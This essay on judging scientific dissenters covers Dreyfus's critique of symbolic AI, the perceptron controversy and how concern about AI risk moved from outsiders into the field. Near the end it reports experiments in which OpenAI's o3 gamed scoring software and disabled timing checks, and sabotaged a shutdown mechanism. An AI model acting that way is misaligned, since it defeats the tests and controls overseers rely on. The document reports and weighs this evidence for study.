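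Anyone can tell a story about how incentives keep the experts in a field from admitting they are wrong. Duesberg's supporters could say that thousands of researchers depended on grants to study HIV, that a drug company was selling AZT, and that nobody's career would benefit from admitting the mistake. This sounds at least as convincing as the story about the Bank of Japan, but its conclusion that HIV is harmless is false. It is just as easy to argue that incentives favored dissent, since a young virologist who proved HIV harmless would have become famous.

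Yudkowsky warns against careless cynicism. Some American infants who could not digest food suffered liver damage from the standard intravenous feed, while a safer one lacked approval. A cynic could explain this by saying that parents don't care about their babies. If that were true, few parents would have gone to much trouble to get the safer feed, but some drove for hours every month to buy it from a hospital in Boston. An explanation based on incentives deserves more weight if it makes a prediction that could turn out wrong.

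Someone who simply distrusted the drug industry would have accepted two such explanations in the history of ulcers, but only one fits the evidence. The first is that drug companies saw no profit in cheap antibiotics. If so, they should have been slow to pay for trials, and they were. The second is that the makers of acid-reducing drugs were protecting their sales. They should then have fought the bacterial theory, but Thagard found that they did not.

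Even a correct account of a field's incentives only gives a reason to ignore the experts' rejection of a claim, not evidence that the claim is true. Suppose a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true before the experts judge it. If a well-run field rejects 10 per cent of true claims and 95 per cent of false ones, rejection lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If a badly run field rejects 90 per cent of true claims and 95 per cent of false ones, the chance stays just under 1 per cent. Showing that the field is badly run therefore makes the claim about nine times as likely as it seemed, but the claim is still almost certainly false.

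### Choosing markers after the fact

The main weakness of all these lists is that they were compiled with hindsight. Gardner collected traits from people he had already classified as cranks. Langmuir described effects that physicists had already abandoned, and his sixth symptom, the slow disappearance of supporters, is visible only when the episode is over. The eight markers in the table have the same defect. Marshall and Warren's perfect score is especially suspect, because a modern idea of good medical research is based partly on work like theirs.

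With only seven cases, it is easy to find a marker that works by chance. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with being right, and each case has a 50 per cent chance of showing it. The chance that it will appear in all five cases where the dissenters were right and in neither of the other two is 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. There are many possible features to consider (Baez's index alone has 36 items), and someone who considers 100 useless ones has a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one that separates the cases perfectly.

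Knowing the outcome also affects the scoring. Because we know that continents move, Wegener's refusal to accept Burmeister's criticism looks like persistence rather than obstinacy. Semmelweis widened his theory after the deaths of October 1847, and a reader could score that as correcting an error or as protecting the theory from contrary evidence.

A fair test would have to remove these advantages. Researchers would write down the markers and the scoring rules before looking at any cases. They would choose the cases by a fixed rule, such as every submission to certain journals in 1960 that contradicted a textbook, so that forgotten failures had the same chance of inclusion as famous successes. Raters would see only documents from before a cut-off date, with names and other clues removed. At least two people would score each case separately, because a marker is of little use if careful readers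 disagree about it. A different group, who had not seen the scores, would decide which claims later evidence had vindicated.

Testing whether a marker separates sound dissenters from cranks would require many cases. If 1 per cent of claims were true, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten true ones. If eight of those ten showed the marker, the real share among true claims could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Medical researchers who study rare diseases get around this problem by comparing a group of patients with similar people who don't have the disease. Historians could likewise take 100 vindicated claims and 100 failed ones from the same fields and years, and count how often each marker appears in each group. Dividing a marker's share among the vindicated claims by its share among the failed ones gives its likelihood ratio. The base rate of true claims would still have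 to come from a full count.

No study design can completely remove hindsight from old cases. An expert rater would recognise continental drift or the germ theory of ulcers however well the documents were disguised, and a rater who did not recognise them might know too little to judge the evidence. Researchers could avoid this by scoring current disputes and waiting for the results, but judging by the vindicated scientists Alexander checked, they might have to wait most of a career.

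## Two earlier dissents in artificial intelligence: Dreyfus and the neural network researchers

Two old disputes about how to build artificial intelligence have run long enough that most of the results are known. Both were challenges to symbolic AI, then the dominant school, which tried to program computers with explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an outsider to the field, argued in 1965 that AI researchers could not reach their goals with the methods they were using. The other dissenters were heterodox insiders, researchers who wanted machines to learn through neural networks, which consist of many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Most of their colleagues dismissed this approach around 1970.

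### A philosopher at RAND

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its work on AI (Brey, 2001). The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

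Dreyfus's easiest target was a set of forecasts from 1957, when Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Eight years later, according to Dreyfus, chess programs still played badly, and a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of them. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little result. Everywhere he looked, he saw quick success on simple cases followed by a halt.

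Dreyfus thought the halt was permanent because people can do things that digital computers can't. They have a background awareness of what might matter, they can tell essential features from accidental ones, and they tolerate ambiguity. His example was a bet on a horse race. A program can compare the horses' past results, but the winner may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No programmer can list every fact that might matter. Language raised a similar problem. The meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the others, so a program that must settle the words one at a time can never begin.

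In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus traced the field's optimism to four assumptions, all of which he rejected:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with nerve cells as on-off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain is like.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can describe intelligent behaviour well enough for a machine to reproduce it, even if people don't follow those rules.
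- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others.

The last two matter most for what machines can do. A computer might play good chess even if human minds and brains work quite differently, but a programmer who relies on rules needs rules that describe good play and facts to apply them to.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

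Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Papert complained that Dreyfus took his own failure to imagine an algorithm as proof that none existed. He also objected that an engineer can learn nothing about how a machine must play chess from how it feels to play. He pointed out that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

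Some of the mistakes Papert found were obvious. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to 20 moves ahead. With only five choices at each move, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences, and a computer that examined a million a second would need three years to choose a move. Dreyfus had also seen that a robot took minutes to pick up a block, and he doubted that it would ever play ping-pong. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easy to change, and that they had since cut the robot's time by a factor of ten.

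But Papert was overconfident too. He thought existing military technology, made smaller, could already produce a ping-pong machine. Google DeepMind didn't report a robot that could play against people at an amateur level until 2024.

The best-known part of the quarrel is a chess game that Dreyfus lost in 1967 to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves under a phrase from his paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. *MacHack Attack* repeats a popular story that he had said no program could beat a ten-year-old, but in his paper he claimed only that one program had lost to a ten-year-old.

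Dreyfus's 1967 game against Mac Hack was poor evidence about computers in general. Papert wrote that the program "very roundly trounced" Dreyfus, while Simon, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". In *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), a chess coach went through the moves and rated Dreyfus a beginner. Mac Hack's tournament results are more informative. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt recalls that the program drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. In its best tournament, he says, it performed at a rating of about 1820, close to the level of the median tournament player. Papert was therefore right that chess programs had not stagnated.

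### Scoring Dreyfus's predictions

Dreyfus's 1965 paper contains a table that sorts tasks by how far a digital computer could ever perform them. Some of its entries can now be compared with what happened:

| Task | Dreyfus in 1965 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Programmable | Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play ends in a draw |
| Chess | Programmable only to a small extent | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
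| Go | Programmable only to a small extent | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, in 2016 |
| Theorems in areas where no general method of proof can exist | Programmable only to a small extent | Two amateurs used GPT-5.2 to prove an open Erdős problem in 2026 |
| Translation that depends on context | Not programmable | Neural networks took over the main online services from 2016 |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Not programmable | Neural networks became good at it from 2012 |

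In the university lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) scores the four areas in which Dreyfus saw stagnation and finds that neural networks now outperform people in all but problem solving. This is hard to establish for translation, since good translators disagree about which version is best, but the general verdict is right. Dreyfus had written that significant progress on these tasks "must await computers of an entirely different sort". That claim was false, since all the systems in Wollowski's table run on digital computers.

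His criticism of hand-written rules was much better. In the 1980s companies built expert systems from rules they collected by interviewing specialists. The systems worked on narrow problems but failed on cases nobody had foreseen, and the rules became hard to maintain. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. After decades of work and millions of entries, it still lacked the everyday understanding he had hoped for. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reports that Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over," and that the historian Daniel Crevier thought time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments right.

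Dreyfus had won his argument against symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence, but he was wrong about chess. He had argued that a chess program needs a definition of "danger" and that this definition depends on the whole position, so a program must either play crudely or reason in circles. Deep Blue did neither, although it was largely a conventional program with a hand-designed way of judging positions. It searched about 200 million positions a second, and this capacity mattered, as Papert had said.

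Current language models handle Dreyfus's circle of word meanings differently. They turn each word into a list of numbers and adjust all the lists together, layer after layer, each based on the others, so no word's meaning has to be settled first. Whether this refutes critics of the epistemological assumption depends on what counts as a rule. A trained network is a formal procedure that reproduces intelligent behaviour, which Dreyfus doubted was possible on a digital computer, but its billions of numbers are not rules that anyone wrote or could have written.

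*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that neural networks escape the problem Dreyfus found in rules, but argues that they reduce context to something calculable and don't care about what is relevant. The dispute is still open in 2026, but since 1965 it has mostly shifted from whether machines could do things to whether they understand what they do.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In his 1968 memo, Papert also compared the "Dreyfusians" to another group of extremists, the romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. This was an unfriendly description of neural network research. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by Dreyfus and his brother, later described symbolic AI as using logic and taking problem solving as its model of intelligence, and neural network research as using statistics and taking learning as its model.

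Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, was the leading network researcher. His perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Whenever it makes a mistake, a simple rule adjusts the weights. If some set of weights gives the right answer every time, the rule will eventually find such a set. Rosenblatt's supporters also made large claims. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

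In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Papert worked out what such a machine can't do. The standard illustration is a perceptron that should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. There are four conditions:

- With neither input on, the total is 0, so 0 must not exceed t.
- With only the first on, a must exceed t.
- With only the second on, b must exceed t.
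- With both on, a + b must not exceed t.

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, a + b is also greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training will help.

Most of the book concerned larger machines, with a layer of fixed detectors between the picture and the adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black points only if at least one detector looks at every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that look at more points as the picture grows. Adding more detectors that each look at only a few points would therefore not solve either problem.

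These theorems are correct, but they don't apply to networks in which the middle layers learn too. Two middle units are enough for the simple example. The first is on if at least one input is on, the second is on only if both are, and the output is yes if the first is on and the second is off. Specialists knew this in 1969, but they had no widely known way to train the middle units. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their intuitive judgement the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important problem. Other people then repeated it as if it had been proved.

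Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own money and authority. Greenblatt, for example, remembers the Pentagon's research agency offering MIT's AI laboratory an extra $400,000 for "a big, new toy". The laboratory spent the money on computer memory. Olazaran adds that people rewrote the history again after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988) complained that the new version gave him a part in "a romantic story".

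Institutions probably explain why so few people checked the guess. But people also had a good technical reason for doubt, since nobody could show a large network with several layers learning anything difficult.

### Backpropagation and ImageNet

Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 and kept working on neural networks although his supervisor had lost faith in them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in Nature that made a training method called backpropagation widely known. Others, including Paul Werbos, had found it earlier. It works as follows:

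1. The network gives an answer to an example, and the computer measures the error.
2. Working backwards from the output, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error.
3. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next example.

The second step multiplies effects. If a small increase in a weight raises a middle unit's output by 0.2 times that increase, and the final answer rises by 3 times any increase in that output, the weight's effect on the answer is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. This requires units that respond smoothly. A perceptron outputs only yes or no, so most small changes have no effect on its output.

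Backpropagation could train networks that the theorems of 1969 did not cover, but it did not win over the field permanently. By the late 1990s, networks were reading handwritten figures on bank cheques, but on many other tasks rival methods did as well with less data and were better understood mathematically. A sceptic in 2005 could reasonably have thought that neural networks had failed a second time.

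The ImageNet contest, first held in 2010, changed that. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and tested them on photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none was right.

| Year | Winner's error rate (per cent) | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | Features designed by hand |
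| 2011 | 25.8 | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 | 15.3 | Neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7 | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7 | Neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6 | Neural network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate 11 points below the runner-up's 26.2 per cent. With 100,000 test photographs, chance would rarely move such a score by more than about 0.3 points, so the gap could not be luck. Within a few years nearly everyone working on image recognition had switched to neural networks.

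The winners added some useful techniques, but their basic method dated from the 1980s. The main changes since then were more data and faster computers. Their network had 60 million weights. The memory that Greenblatt's laboratory bought in the 1960s, one of the largest in the world at the time, held about 260,000 words, enough for less than 1 per cent of them. Papert's remark about capacity turned out to apply best to neural networks, which he had helped to discredit.

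In 2024 Hinton, by then also known for his warnings about AI risk, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, who had worked on networks in the 1980s. ImageNet and the results that followed had already vindicated the neural network researchers, and the prize was a sign that their approach had been adopted. All the leading AI systems in 2026 are based on neural networks, so nobody disputes that the networks work, though some critics doubt that they will be enough for human-level intelligence.

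### A contest and a claim about principle

Hinton's group had to label photographs under rules that someone else had set. They didn't have to persuade anyone that brains learn by adjusting weights, or that symbolic AI was mistaken. But a contest can vindicate a method only once the method works well enough to win. With the data and computers of 1990, neural networks would probably have lost, just as John Lykoudis's ulcer pill might have failed a trial even though he was right that infection causes ulcers.

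Dreyfus never said what would count as a "significant" development, so no contest could have settled his main claim. Papert argued that this left Dreyfus with a dilemma over Greenblatt's chess program. If the program was not significant, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would soon surpass people, which was no reason to call researchers deluded. If it was significant, his way of finding the limits of computers had already failed once.

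In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, made a more precise sceptical claim when he bet AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert later joined the bet against him. Levy won in 1978, but a program called Deep Thought beat him easily in 1989. His claim was testable and limited to ten years, so it could be right without implying anything about what computers could do in principle.

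Both disputes affect how much weight to give agreement among AI experts. The experts of the 1970s accepted some theorems about one kind of network, and most also accepted a forecast about other kinds. The theorems still hold, but the forecast failed. The field replaced its central method within one career. Hinton was a graduate student when networks were out of favour and 64 when his group won ImageNet. The forecast was also hardly a consensus in the strict sense, because many who repeated it had probably never examined networks with several layers.

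Leading AI researchers have been too hopeful about their own methods, as Simon was in his 1957 predictions, as well as too dismissive of other people's. Their agreement about what machines will or won't be able to do deserves less weight than virologists' agreement about HIV, which rests on death rates and randomised trials.

That doesn't make any particular dissenter more likely to be right. Dreyfus had good reasons for rejecting symbolic AI and was still wrong about digital computers. Nobody seems to have counted the other minority approaches of the 1970s that failed, so the return of neural networks is weak evidence of how often such approaches succeed.

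## How concern about AI risk began outside the field and moved into it

Scientists raised the possibility of AI risk before artificial intelligence had a name, but for about half a century almost nobody worked on it. The people who began working on it around 2000 had no training or position in AI research. By 2023 some of the field's most eminent researchers shared their concern, although others still thought it misplaced.

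### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded the theory of computing, expected thinking machines to surpass people soon after they first appeared. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) argued that such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should at some stage expect them "to take control". He also expected great opposition to building them "unless we have advanced greatly in religious toleration from the days of Galileo".

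In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener described how people could lose control of machines. He pointed to a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Machines could therefore surprise their designers, and they might act too fast for anyone to step in. He imagined a learning machine in charge of a country's weapons. It couldn't learn from real wars fought this way, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that people who can't interrupt a machine had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want.

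The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added an argument about speed. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

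I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines by claiming that human survival depended on building one soon. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes biographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good thought international competition would keep anyone from stopping.

His argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last. If every redesign added 50 per cent to a machine's ability, ten redesigns would multiply it by 58. If the first added 50 per cent, the second 25, the third 12.5 and so on, its ability would stay below 2.4 times the starting level. People still disagree about which of these is closer to the truth.

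### An institute and its mailing lists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to revive the subject, never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In September 1998, aged 19, he was debating the future of intelligence on an email list for technology enthusiasts. A selection of the posts, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), includes two by Yudkowsky and others by the economist Robin Hanson and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones.

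At first Yudkowsky wanted to hurry the singularity along. The charter of a mailing list launched in March 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*, committed its members to achieving it "as fast as possible". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to spend his life bringing it about. In July 2000 he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Within a few years he had decided that a superintelligent machine would not be kind to people unless someone designed it to be. The institute came to describe its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

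The institute reached people through annual conferences from 2006 to 2012 and two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, according to Timelines Wiki. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the same case in academic writing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* credits a paper he published in 2003 with popularising the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything else.

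Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who were outsiders to AI research, revived a concern that the field had inherited and dropped. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarks on how closely Wiener had anticipated the site's themes.

### Silence, a panel and the planet Mars

Scott Alexander recalled on Slate Star Codex that around 2007 hardly any AI experts were seriously worried about the risk, but none had rejected the idea either. If he is right, there was no consensus yet for Yudkowsky to defy.

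That changed in 2009. Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 of them. The chairs' interim report, published that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but in effect it treated the claim as worth testing. It wanted research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

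The panel's scepticism is evidence against the early warnings, since its members were specialists who had looked at the question, but it isn't strong evidence. Only one of three subgroups dealt with long-term dangers, and the interim report recommends sharing the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable but doesn't give them. The closest it comes is a remark that researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

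Andrew Ng, a panel member who later became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, did give reasons. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might be serious in hundreds or thousands of years, but nobody could work on it productively now. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and gave the example of translation programs, which had read far more text than any person could and still translated much worse. The next year, Fortune (2016) reported, he told a conference in San Francisco that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

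Ng's Mars comparison implied that advanced AI was remote and that working on its risks so early was of little use. His view of the timing now looks wrong. Neural networks began to take over translation in 2016, and language models trained on large amounts of text can now do much of what he thought was remote. His doubt about the usefulness of early work has held up better. Yudkowsky's institute (by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) spent years on the mathematics of idealised reasoning machines, and little of that work applies to today's language models. In 2020 its director wrote that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

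### The field's opinion shifts

In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He added that researchers in the field had not predicted the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers).

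The concern gained publicity at about the same time. According to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, and Elon Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat that October. An open letter from recognised AI experts, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, followed within months, and Musk gave $10 million for such research.

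Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, became the most prominent insider to take up the cause. His *What if* (2015) addressed what would happen if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control, and in 2016 he founded a research centre on the problem at Berkeley. Alexander joked in 2015 that future textbooks would credit Russell with discovering AI risk single-handedly and remember the Berkeley outsiders as silly people who parroted him. That hasn't happened so far. A doctoral thesis in AI, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits Yudkowsky and especially Bostrom with bringing the concern to the mainstream media, and Transformer traces the modern field back to Yudkowsky.

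For several more years, most researchers paid little attention. A guide for teachers of AI, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), described the singularity as a problem that was probably unlikely but had extremely high stakes. The preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI at length.

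The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed this. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Weeks later he, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In July 2026 employees of AI laboratories published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

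AI researchers still disagree about the risk. Late in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 per cent. About 15 per cent of those invited took part, so people who cared about the subject may be over-represented. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken.

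The converts' support is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. If one expert's support doubles the odds on a claim, five who examined it independently multiply the odds by 32, but five who all trust the same person only double them. Hinton appears to have changed his mind for his own reasons. He had expected human-level AI to take 30 to 50 years or longer, but then noticed that copies of a digital network can pool everything they learn, which brains can't do. Bengio drew partly on Russell's arguments, so his support isn't fully independent of Russell's.

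### Scoring the early claims

The early warnings contained many claims, some of which later events have tested.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will exploit flaws in the goals people set | Wiener, 1960; Bostrom, 2003 | Language models cheat on tests | Borne out in existing systems |
| Machines with almost any goal will resist being switched off | Steve Omohundro, 2008 | Some models do so in experiments | Partly borne out |
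| AI could become very powerful within decades | Good, 1965; Singularity Institute, 2000 | Language models write software and prove new theorems | Largely borne out |
| It will arrive by a certain date | Good, 1959; Singularity Institute, early 2000s | It did not | Wrong |
| People will write the program for it | Singularity Institute, 2000 | Networks learn from examples instead | Wrong |
| Self-improvement will be sudden | Good, 1965; Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI speeds up AI research, but gradually | Not borne out so far |
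| Superintelligent AI will probably cause a catastrophe | Yudkowsky and others | None | Untested |

The claim about flawed goals has held up best. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on programming tasks. In one case, it was asked to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, submitted it and disabled part of the timing. The model cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts on one set of tasks, where it could often see how the scoring worked, and in under 1 per cent on another. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and others, noted in February 2026 that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often.

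These results fit Wiener's warning closely, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Models would also cheat on tests in a world where engineers could fix such faults before they became dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is modest. It is still above 1, because the warnings would have looked much less credible if AI systems had always done what people meant.

The evidence also goes against one idea behind the warnings, that a machine would be too literal-minded to grasp what people want. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended this kind of cheating, it answered no every time. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always expected a superintelligent machine to understand what people want but not care. Either way, the remaining problem is getting machines to act on what they understand.

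The evidence on whether AI models resist being switched off is harder to interpret. Palisade Research, a group concerned about AI risk, warned o3 that the computer would shut down partway through a series of maths problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when instructed to allow it. This could be the self-preservation drive that the computer scientist Omohundro predicted, or o3 may simply have learned in training that finishing the task earns a reward. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, are repeating the mistakes of those who taught sign language to apes 50 years ago and saw what they hoped to see. Most claims of rogue AI behaviour come from a small, close-knit group that expected to find it.

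The record on timing is poor. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", according to Open Philanthropy (2016), which means between 1972 and 1989. In its early days, the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The institute was just as wrong about the kind of AI that would be built. It expected to design a mind in code that the mind could later read and rewrite. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of neural networks, and in 2023 he admitted that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become. Good judged neural networks better. Barrat reports that Good evaluated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron for IBM in 1960 and thought networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

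Sudden self-improvement has not happened, though a slower kind has begun. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had found a way to shorten Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. METR found that the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. This is very fast by ordinary standards, but in a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky thought a single project might get far ahead of the world in weeks or less. Instead, several companies have stayed close together. He can correctly answer that Good's argument applies only once a machine surpasses people at AI research as a whole, but this also means that gradual progress before that point cannot count against the claim.

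This record depends on which claims are counted, as it did with Velikovsky's predictions. Counting the young Yudkowsky's forecasts about molecular machines would reveal more failures. But sceptics made mistakes too. In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attacked the effective altruism movement (which tries to do as much good as possible with evidence and calculation) for worrying about a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He credits the people he criticised with taking powerful AI seriously, but not with being right about its dangers, on which they disagreed.

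### The eight markers applied

The scores below are for Yudkowsky and his institute because they were the clearest outsiders. The scoring rules are the same as for Galileo, Duesberg and the others.

| Marker | 2009 | 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the evidence | ½ | 1 | In 2009 they knew theory better than machine learning; they now follow the experiments closely |
| Proposes a test | 0 | ½ | Researchers can test parts of the argument, but not its conclusion |
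| Corrects errors | 1 | ½ | Yudkowsky gave up his plan to hurry the singularity; later mistakes changed his reasons more than his conclusion |
| Has some specialists' support | ½ | 1 | At first a few researchers such as Omohundro; later Russell, Hinton and Bengio |
| Gains evidence | 0 | ½ | New evidence supports some claims and contradicts others |
| Explains the experts' mistake | 1 | ½ | Most experts had not looked in 2009; many have since looked and still disagree |
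| Limits the claim | ½ | 0 | They went from warning of a risk to predicting extinction |
| Fits the measurements | 1 | 1 | They contradict no measurements, though there are few to contradict |
| Total | 4½ | 5 | |

Yudkowsky's total of 5 equals Galileo's in 1632 and Duesberg's in 1989, so the markers can't be used to tell whether he is right. They do distinguish him from Velikovsky and from Duesberg in 2000, who each scored 1.

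The zero for limiting the claim is the lowest score in 2026. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title presents catastrophe as nearly certain if the technology is built. Bostrom's 2014 book was far more tentative and would have earned a full point. Most specialists who now worry about AI risk also hold the weaker view that a catastrophe is possible and serious enough to work on, so their support adds much less to the case for near-certainty.

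Correcting errors is the most debatable marker. Yudkowsky has publicly changed his mind about important matters, which Duesberg never did about HIV. But he once expected hand-written programs to cause human extinction, and he now expects trained networks to cause it. The conclusion may be sound because, as he argues, the danger comes from intelligence itself, however people build it. But his conclusion would also have stayed the same if he had settled on it before working out the reasons.

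### Money, friends and publicity

Some critics think concern about AI risk spread for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the AI safety community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists understand and justify their giving, including in AI safety.

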